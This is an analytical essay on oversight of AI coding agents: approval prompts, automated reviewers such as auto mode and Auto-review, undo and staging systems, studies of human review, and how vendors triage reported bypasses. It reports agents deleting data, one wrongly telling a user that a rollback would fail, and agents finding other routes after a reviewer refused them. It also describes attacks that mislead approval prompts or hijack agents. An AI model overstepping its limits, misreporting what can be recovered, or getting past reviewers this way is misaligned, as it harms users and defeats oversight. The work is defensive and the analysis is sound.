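OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. It reviews only calls that would otherwise need the user's approval, mostly requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* shows that it differs from auto mode in several other ways:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's messages to the user | Removed | Included |
| Tool results | Removed | Relevant ones included |
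| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit | Asks the user | Ends the turn |
| Source code | Not released | Published, with the reviewer's policy |

Codex's reviewer sees tool results, so it could check the address book and notice the wrong Dana. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written and messages in which the agent may argue for its own request. Neither reviewer sees the agent's hidden reasoning.

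*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Manual approval would have required a prompt for each of the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

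On synthetic tests, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of prompt-injection attempts to run code or steal data. The second figure drops to 90.2% if it includes attempts to delete or tamper with data, though OpenAI's staff often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious. These results don't show whether OpenAI's reviewer is better than auto mode's, which caught 83% of real overreach, because OpenAI made up its test cases.

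OpenAI's 99.1% approval rate comes from requests that users had approved. Users may have been wrong to approve some of the 0.9% that the reviewer refused.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that it isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their benchmarks, such as deleting a project's source code, would have happened inside the sandbox and never reached Codex's reviewer.

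### The case against replacing the user

Willison accepts that a reviewer works better than constant prompts, but notes that auto mode still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. A user who switches modes may also give the agent more work. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode. But the testers in the experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands, so by those figures an auto-mode user would have to face nearly eight times as many for the same number to get through. Auto mode could be less safe for someone who actually reads every prompt, and Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for those users.

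Correlated errors are a harder problem because, in Claude Code, one Claude model usually reviews another. If the agent wrongly takes "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history, the reviewer may make the same mistake. Removing the agent's prose from what the reviewer sees keeps the agent from passing on its reasoning, but two similar models can still reach the same wrong conclusion separately. A weakness in the reviewer also affects everyone who relies on it, whereas human users differ in the mistakes they make. An attacker can practise exploiting that weakness on their own copy of the product before attacking anyone else.

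Refusals may not hold either, which the formula accounts for with the factor *h*. If an agent tried three versions of a harmful call and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and the agent is instructed not to try, but Anthropic hasn't published one.

Auto mode is also hard for outsiders to test. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, could test it only inside Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't released its source. The researchers had to get the agent to propose each test call, so they couldn't score calls it never made. Users can print the default rules, but Anthropic can change the model that applies them, so independent results may soon be outdated. Codex's published code and policy make outside testing easier, but they also help anyone looking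 for gaps.

Some users want to make certain decisions themselves. Vorwerck's article describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages. An engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, which makes their exceptions stronger evidence.

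### Where the user still decides

Anthropic made auto mode available to all Claude Code users on 10 July 2026. In recent versions, it is the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, and most Claude apps were due to follow in the last week of October.

Users who have chosen a default other than auto mode keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Claude Code starts in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and for runs without a person present. In unattended runs, it refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

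Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An ask rule can keep that decision with the user for particular tools, because Claude Code applies the rule before the call reaches the reviewer. A user could let the agent edit and test code freely but require a prompt before every use of `send_email`.

Anthropic similarly divides review in Claude Duet, its agent app for professionals and small businesses. Automated systems review the app's actions, but it also asks the user before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes anything, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. Some actions, such as trading securities, remain restricted even if the user approves them.

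## Checkpoints, undo and review after the fact

Approval prompts, standing permissions and automated reviewers all require a decision on whether to allow an action before anyone has seen its effects. A host can instead run the action in a way the user can undo, and ask the user to judge the result. The user can then read a list of the files `make clean` deleted instead of having to predict them.

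In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call review after the fact "post-facto validation" and argue that it is often easier than checking code in advance. They compare it to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but accept that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report.

### Four ways to keep an action recoverable

A snapshot is a copy of the state taken before an action. The action takes effect at once, and the user can restore the copy later. Restoring it may also remove good changes made since then, including the user's own.

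With staging, the agent's changes go to a separate area. The real files stay the same until the user commits the changes (makes them permanent).

A compensating action does the opposite of the original one, such as deleting a calendar event that the agent created. It can work when nobody can restore the earlier state, but it leaves traces. The event's guests will have received both an invitation and a cancellation.

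Delayed execution gives the user a set time to cancel an action before it takes effect. For example, a mail program might hold each message for 30 seconds. Unlike a staged change, a delayed action goes ahead if the user does nothing, so a short delay doesn't protect someone whose agent works overnight.

From the easiest to recover to the hardest, six common actions would rank roughly like this:

| Action | How to recover | What may remain |
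|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file | Restore a snapshot or reject the staged edit | Little, if nobody has used the file since |
| Delete a local file | Restore a snapshot or backup | A total loss, if there is no copy |
| Change a database | Cancel before the commit, or restore a backup after it | Decisions that people made using the wrong data |
| Make a payment | Ask for a refund or reversal | Fees, or the whole loss if the recipient refuses |
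| Send an email | Cancel during a delay, or send a correction | Whatever the recipient has already read |
| Disclose a secret | Replace it, if it is a password or key | Whatever somebody learned or did with it |

Undo can't take back a disclosed secret, because it only restores state that the user controls. If an agent sends a private key to an attacker, the attacker still has the key after the user restores the computer. The user can replace the key so that the stolen copy stops working, but there is no way to replace a medical record or a confidential quarterly report.

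### GoEX and generated undo actions

GoEX is a prototype runtime from April 2024 that pairs actions with ways to undo them. For files, it can use Git, the version-control system. For databases, it can hold a change open until the user commits it or rolls it back. Holding the change open guarantees that the user can return to the earlier state, but other people may have to wait for the database in the meantime.

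The alternative is to have a language model write a reverse operation. GoEX can test an action and its reversal in an isolated container, on a copy of the files or a small imitation of the database. For outside services, it keeps a table of known reversals and has the model write a new one when the table has no match. It then records whether the reversal worked, so that the model is wrong "at most once". But one failure could destroy something irreplaceable. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and limit the agent to the actions it lists.

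For irreversible actions, such as sending an email, Patil and colleagues propose damage confinement, which limits the worst that can happen. A user might let the agent read mail but not send it. The prototype also searches the user's request for the names of services and releases only the matching credentials, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't give the agent access to the user's bank. This wouldn't stop the agent from sending a Slack message to the wrong person. The paper describes a design and doesn't measure how often the generated reversals work.

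### A filesystem that holds changes for review

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS after analysing 290 reports of agents misusing files. The system combines staging with snapshots, and sits between the agent and the computer's filesystem. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and shows the agent a merged view, as if the original had changed. It records every creation, edit, deletion and renaming in a journal, and by default takes a snapshot after each command.

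Suppose the agent builds a project that includes a malicious component. The build script changes the user's shell settings and tries to read a private key. YoloFS stages the settings change. It can't reverse a read, so it pauses the attempt and asks the user about that file. After the command, the agent sees a summary of what changed and can return to the previous snapshot.

At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and which accesses YoloFS blocked. The user can commit the changes, discard them or leave them for later. The agent can't commit its own changes. If the agent went back to an earlier snapshot, the changes it abandoned stay in the journal for the user to inspect.

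The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in only one project. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, it saw that a code style checker had deleted two files and treated this as suspicious. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, as when a deployment script deleted the source code after copying it elsewhere. YoloFS still held those changes, so a user could have rejected them.

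Nobody tested whether real users would notice a missing file. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out. A real session might change hundreds of files, and users could then approve one large review at the end as quickly as they approve many small prompts.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it succeeded about equally often. Codex without YoloFS also needed 0.4. The test program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so more cautious users would see more prompts. YoloFS covers only files, so it can't hold back an email or a payment. It also doesn't ask before a command reads the project's own code, so a hostile script with network access could send that code out.

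### What current checkpoints leave out

Coding agents already offer simpler forms of undo. Claude Code saves checkpoints that let the user rewind a session, but according to Anthropic's documentation, they cover only edits made with Claude's file-editing tools. If the agent deletes a file with a shell command, rewinding won't bring it back. The same limit applies to Anthropic's kit for building agents, which tracks only changes made with three listed tools.

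Visual Studio Code lets users keep or undo each of an agent's edits. According to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, changes made by terminal commands and scripts don't appear in that list, so users have to look for them separately. The editor also has checkpoints that restore the workspace and the chat history, which GitHub (2025) announced that August. Copilot's command-line version takes a snapshot of the workspace whenever the user enters a prompt. GitHub presents its undo command as a way to reverse a session's changes, including those from shell commands. But these snapshots can't restore a remote database that a command altered.

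Users of the first two features can therefore easily undo an edit they could have read line by line, but the effects of an opaque command may be permanent. Git can reverse only some of these effects. Zhong and colleagues point out that it doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, and that an agent can delete the folder where Git keeps its history.

Recovery often fails in practice. Among the reported cases with information on recovery, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. One Cursor user had turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

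The agent may also be wrong about whether recovery is possible. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database and told him that a rollback wouldn't work. He tried it anyway and got the data back. Users therefore need a way to check whether their data can be recovered, and to restore it, without relying on the agent.

### How well people review finished work

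Being able to undo an action protects the user only if someone notices the mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (February 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of people checking an agent that searches the web.

In the first, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

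The second study compared summaries of the agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers added the list to the agent's full record and linked each item to its evidence. The counts below follow from the averages they published:

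| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence that confidence rose is only slightly stronger. Confidence may have risen because the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if it hadn't.

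Developers also take shortcuts when they review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The researchers identified four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. Participants talked most about review and rarely monitored, whereas more than half of the developers in the survey said they watch the agent work. The interviewed developers gave their agents small tasks, which may have made monitoring seem unnecessary. Twelve of them worked at one company, and the interviews date from mid-2025.

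Some developers read every line, but others skimmed the output, relied on passing tests, trusted the agent in areas they didn't know, or assumed it had followed its plan. These shortcuts save time, and tests can be good evidence that code works. But like code review, they miss actions that leave no trace in the code.

### Checking during the task or at the end

If an agent makes a mistake early in a long task and the user checks only the result, the agent may have to redo most of the work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues built a model that places checks to minimise the total time (*When Should Users Check?*, 2025).

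A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has *N* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. Checking a step or the final result takes time *c*, looking back through the record takes *d* per step, and redoing a step takes *r*. If an early mistake spoils everything after it and the second attempt always succeeds, the expected times, beyond the first run itself, are

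check every step: *N* × [*c* + (1 − *p*) × *r*]

check only the end: *c* + Σ *p*ᵐ⁻¹ × (1 − *p*) × [*m* × *d* + (*N* − *m* + 1) × *r*]

where the sum runs over *m*, the step with the first mistake, from 1 to *N*. For ten steps, with *c* and *d* at 5 seconds and *r* at 20:

| Chance that each step is right | Check every step | Check only the end |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 s | 103 s |
| 99% | 52 s | 18 s |

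As agents become more accurate, checking only the result becomes the cheaper choice. Between the two extremes, a few well-placed checks can beat both.

Zhou and colleagues tested their model's schedule of checks with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

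The simulated agent got 87.5% to 93% of steps right, and every task in the comparison contained a mistake. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks, and checking would save less time. The model also measures only time, so an email sent to the wrong person would count only as a step to redo. The researchers suggest adding factors besides time to the model, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is.

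### When review comes too late

Review after the fact is too late once information has left the user's control or other people have acted on the result. If an agent enters a wrong price in a shop's database, restoring the old price doesn't cancel the orders customers have already placed at the wrong one.

Undo also comes too late if the last good copy no longer exists when the user notices the harm. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% remained unaware. These figures probably understate slow discovery, because people rarely report harm that nobody has found. Keeping snapshots for weeks would help with deleted files, but not with a leaked password that an attacker can use within minutes.

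Payments and disclosures therefore still need a prompt beforehand. For email, the host can instead have the agent save a draft for the user to read and send. The user sees the whole message in their own mail program, but someone with 20 drafts waiting may send them without reading each one.

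## Whether approval counts as a security boundary

Payments and disclosures still depend on an approval prompt beforehand, so it matters what a vendor promises about that prompt. If a researcher reports a way to get a harmful action past it, the vendor can treat the problem as a flaw in its product or as a mistake by the user. Its choice depends largely on whether it regards approval as a security boundary, a separation it commits to defend.

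### How a vendor triages a report

Triage is the vendor's decision about how to classify a report. Under its published criteria for Windows, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance if a problem violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, by default, it will only consider a change for the next version. A component counts as a boundary only if Microsoft has named it as one.

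A report that passes triage can lead to a fix, an entry in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a reward for the researcher. The CVE entry lets users check whether their version is affected.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes companies that paid researchers for reporting flaws but didn't publicise the flaws. Anthropic pays $100 for a report that leads it only to document a risk, and under its policy it decides at its "sole discretion" what counts as a vulnerability.

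Researchers who disagree with a vendor's decision can still publish their findings. In February 2026, Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, reported a way to escape Codex's sandbox. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour but declined the report because it was outside the scope of its bug bounty and didn't affect the default product. Zero Day Initiative then told OpenAI that it would publish an advisory even without a fix.

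### The precedent of User Account Control

Windows has had a similar consent prompt since Vista, which introduced User Account Control (UAC). Most of a user's programs run with limited rights, and UAC asks for consent when one needs administrator rights.

Microsoft soon said it wouldn't defend this prompt as a security boundary. Neowin's *Microsoft: UAC not a Security Feature* quotes Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, who wrote that ways around UAC, however easy, were not security bugs. The designers had deliberately left openings to keep older programs working and Windows convenient. Microsoft also conceded that attackers could trick people into approving a UAC prompt, according to eWeek's *Microsoft: UAC Can Be Hijacked by Social Engineering*.

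According to Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, the design was weak because the limited user and the administrator were the same account with different rights, so they shared files and settings that a limited program could tamper with. In Windows 7, Microsoft reduced the number of prompts by letting some of its own programs gain administrator rights without one, and attackers found ways to misuse those programs. Users could set UAC to prompt every time, but few did.

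A public collection lists 81 techniques for getting around UAC. Microsoft has blocked some of them in major updates without acknowledging it, others still work on Windows 11, and malware regularly uses known ones. Agent vendors run a similar risk when they reduce consent fatigue by exempting apparently safe calls from approval, because an attacker can look for ways to do harm with exempt calls.

Microsoft still doesn't count UAC as a security boundary. When the security firm Fortra reported a UAC bypass in 2024, Microsoft refused to treat it as a vulnerability and pointed to its published list of features that aren't security boundaries, according to Dark Reading. Microsoft's current criteria class UAC as "defense-in-depth", meaning that it adds some protection but isn't a robust defence. By default, Microsoft doesn't fix UAC bypasses, and it pays no bounty for them.

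Microsoft's replacement, Administrator Protection, creates a hidden, separate account for administrator work, asks the user to approve every such operation, and withdraws the rights when the program ends. Microsoft makes a stronger promise about this design, calling it a new security boundary and committing to fix any security bugs reported in it. Google Project Zero found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently, and Microsoft fixed them all. In June 2026, Microsoft gave another bypass a public identifier in *CVE-2026-42829 Windows Administrator Protection Secure Feature Bypass Vulnerability*.

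Few people have this protection so far. Microsoft disabled the feature on 1 December 2025 because of a compatibility problem, and in April 2026 its documentation still described the rollout as postponed.

The new boundary also has a limit that matters for agents. Google Project Zero assumed that an attack that triggers a Windows prompt doesn't cross the boundary, even though the user may not be able to tell from the program named in the prompt what it will do with administrator rights. On that reading, Microsoft promises that the user will be asked, but not that the prompt will contain enough information for them to decide.

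### Skipped, misleading and truthful prompts

Reports about agents' approval prompts fall into three groups, which match three factors in the earlier formula. In the first, the host runs an action without showing the prompt it should have shown (*a*). In the second, the prompt misleads the user (*s*). In the third, the prompt describes a harmful action accurately, and the user approves it anyway (*r*).

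Anthropic accepts reports of skipped prompts. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-33068* describes a version of the project-settings problem in which a repository could stop Claude Code's trust dialog from appearing. According to the entry, this was a flaw because it made it easier for an attacker to run tools without the user's explicit consent. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.53.

In May 2026 Anthropic was also working on a broader fix for ways to bypass the approval prompt that Claude Code shows before running commands. It still welcomed reports of such bypasses, but warned that it would probably close many as duplicates. It doesn't accept reports about prompts that users have turned off. If a user lets Claude Code edit files automatically and another program then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers the result the user's responsibility.

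Cursor and OpenAI have also fixed flaws that let their agents skip approval prompts. In 2025, Cursor fixed a flaw (CVE-2025-54135) that let its agent create sensitive settings files without approval, even though editing them required it. OpenAI fixed a flaw reported by the security firm Check Point (CVE-2025-61260) that let Codex run tool-server commands from a repository's configuration without asking the user.

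### One flaw, reported to six vendors

Vendors disagree about misleading approval prompts. *GhostApproval*, published by the security firm Wiz in July 2026, describes a flaw that let a harmless-looking project file stand in for a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer, so that editing the project file changed the sensitive one. Wiz reported the flaw to the makers of six coding assistants.

Cursor treated the report as a critical vulnerability. Its editor had shown the harmless name, and a user who clicked "Accept" changed the sensitive file. Cursor released a fix and a CVE on 5 June, just over three months after it received the report.

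Anthropic rejected the report within a day. Claude Code had asked the user to approve an edit to the harmless name, although the model had identified the real target in its reasoning. The company replied that the scenario was outside its threat model (the attacks it undertakes to defend against) because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder and had then explicitly approved the edit.

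Wiz called Anthropic's position coherent but argued that informed consent requires accurate information. If the prompt names the wrong file, the user's consent is "formally present but substantively empty". Wiz said it had no definitive answer but noted that most of the vendors, including Google, Amazon and Cursor, had chosen to fix the problem.

That comparison includes too few relevant cases to establish an industry norm. Amazon's and Windsurf's assistants changed the file before the user could answer, and Augment's never asked. Only Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity showed a misleading prompt in time for the user to refuse. Two of those three vendors fixed the problem and one declined.

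Claude Code now shows the warning that Wiz wanted, but accounts differ on when it first appeared. Anthropic says the warning shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* places the change around the time Wiz published its findings. Perhaps the February warning didn't cover the case Wiz tested. Anthropic issued no CVE for this flaw, so users have no official list of affected versions.

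### When the danger is above the visible part

Another disputed case is a prompt that is neither clearly misleading nor clearly truthful. In *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop*, researchers at the security firm Checkmarx got Claude Code to propose a command followed by so much reassuring text that the user had to scroll up in the prompt to see the dangerous part.

Anthropic declined the report because the user still had to choose "Yes". It said users are responsible for reviewing the whole prompt, "including scrolling up", and that it would want to know about any way to run the command without consent. Checkmarx praised Anthropic for applying its policy clearly and consistently, but disagreed because an attacker can easily hide the danger this way and users don't yet expect it the way they expect phishing. The researchers said the trick worked on every developer they tried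 it on, but didn't say how many that was, and they acknowledged that the agent didn't behave the same way in every run.

With the cases from earlier sections, the public record looks like this:

| Vendor | The prompt was skipped | The prompt misled the user |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fixed, with a CVE | Declined the reports from Wiz and Checkmarx |
| Cursor | Fixed, with a CVE | Fixed, with a CVE |
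| Google | Fixed in Gemini CLI's headless mode | Fixed in Antigravity |
| Microsoft (Windows) | Fixes bypasses of Administrator Protection, but not of UAC by default | No fix by default for UAC, and apparently no bypass for Administrator Protection |
| OpenAI | Fixed, with a CVE | Told PromptArmor that Codex was working as intended |

Most of the entries rest on one or two reports, so they don't show how a vendor would treat the next report. It is hard to find a case where any of these vendors treated a user's approval as a vulnerability when the prompt showed the action plainly and truthfully.

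Some of these reports can go to a separate bug bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 for safety problems that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which somebody else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak data. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the scope includes Codex and connectors, and rewards go up to $7,500.

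This approach starts from the harm rather than the protection that failed, so a hijacking could qualify even if no boundary was broken. But the announcement doesn't specify whether a user's approval would disqualify a report. The announcement also requires the attack to work at least half the time, so an attack with a 40% success rate wouldn't qualify, even though it would hijack about 400 of every 1,000 agents it reached.

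### What a vendor can reasonably promise

A vendor can't guarantee that users will judge well. The same deletion can be a disaster for one user and what another wanted, and the host can't always tell which. If the prompt was accurate, there may be nothing to fix. Treating every regretted approval as a vulnerability would also overwhelm the people who handle reports. If a million users each approved 50 calls a day and regretted one approval in 100,000, they could file 500 reports a day.

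Promising less can also be more honest, and Microsoft at least warned administrators not to rely on UAC by stating that it isn't a security boundary. But fixing UAC's weaknesses then stopped being a priority, which benefited attackers.

Vendors and security organisations also present approval as a safeguard, though. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, cites human approval as a mitigation for prompt injection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*. Anthropic lists its permission system first among Claude Code's core protections against the same attack. If an attacker can control what the user sees in the approval prompt, approval offers little protection against prompt injection.

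A vendor can test whether the host raised the prompt, showed the call truthfully and ran exactly what the user approved. These are facts about the software that can be checked without judging whether the user was careful, so the vendor can reasonably take responsibility for them. Triage would then exclude cases where a user regrets approving a truthful prompt.

Truthfulness is the hardest of the three to define. One test is whether a user who read the entire prompt could have told the harmful call from a harmless one. In the case Wiz reported, nobody could have, because the prompt would have been the same for an ordinary settings file. In Checkmarx's case, a very careful user could have found the command. That makes Anthropic's refusal easier to defend, but the company could still have kept the command in view.

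The test is too strict for `make clean`, because the command can do harm through a script that the prompt doesn't show. The vendor's duty should therefore also depend on what information the host has or can easily get. The host can easily look up a file's real location before showing the prompt, as Wiz recommends, but it can't easily predict everything a script will do. A vendor could reasonably promise to show the real file and to warn the user when a script's effects are unknown.

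### Who bears the loss

In its documentation, Anthropic makes Claude Code's users responsible for checking that proposed code and commands are safe before they approve them. This is fair if the approval prompt shows users what they need to judge safety, but not if the prompt is misleading, because they are then responsible for something they could not see.

In early June 2026, Anthropic's documentation described the rule that keeps Claude Code from writing outside the project folder as a clear security boundary. By 27 June, Anthropic had revised it to explain that "the boundary is a permission prompt" and that an approved command can write anywhere the user's account can. It advised users who want a firmer limit to turn on the sandbox. The newer wording is more accurate, but users who relied on the older wording may have approved commands they would otherwise have run in a sandbox.

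Legal liability depends on the contract and on the law where the user lives, not on documentation or a triage decision. Software companies often limit their liability for such losses, but these limits don't hold everywhere. Microsoft acknowledges in the disclaimer of its June advisory, for instance, that some US states don't allow companies to exclude liability for certain kinds of damage. Unless a contract or a court shifts the loss, it stays with the user, the user's employer, or people who never saw a prompt.

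By contrast, the dynamic-linking rules in European payment law, described earlier, make the payment provider responsible for what the payer sees and approves. No comparable rule seems to cover an agent's file edits or emails.

Automated review doesn't move responsibility to the vendor either. After Rehberger reported his attack on auto mode, Anthropic told him that the product was working as designed. According to his paraphrase in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the rest of the reply described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". The user would then bear the loss from a call they neither saw nor approved.

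Rehberger argues that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and control over network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* likewise treats Codex's sandbox separately from its approval policy. But OpenAI also declined Zero Day Initiative's report about the sandbox, so even a technical limit depends on the vendor's commitment to fixing it. A company choosing an agent could ask the vendor to state in writing which bypasses it will fix and disclose, and whether those include misleading prompts.
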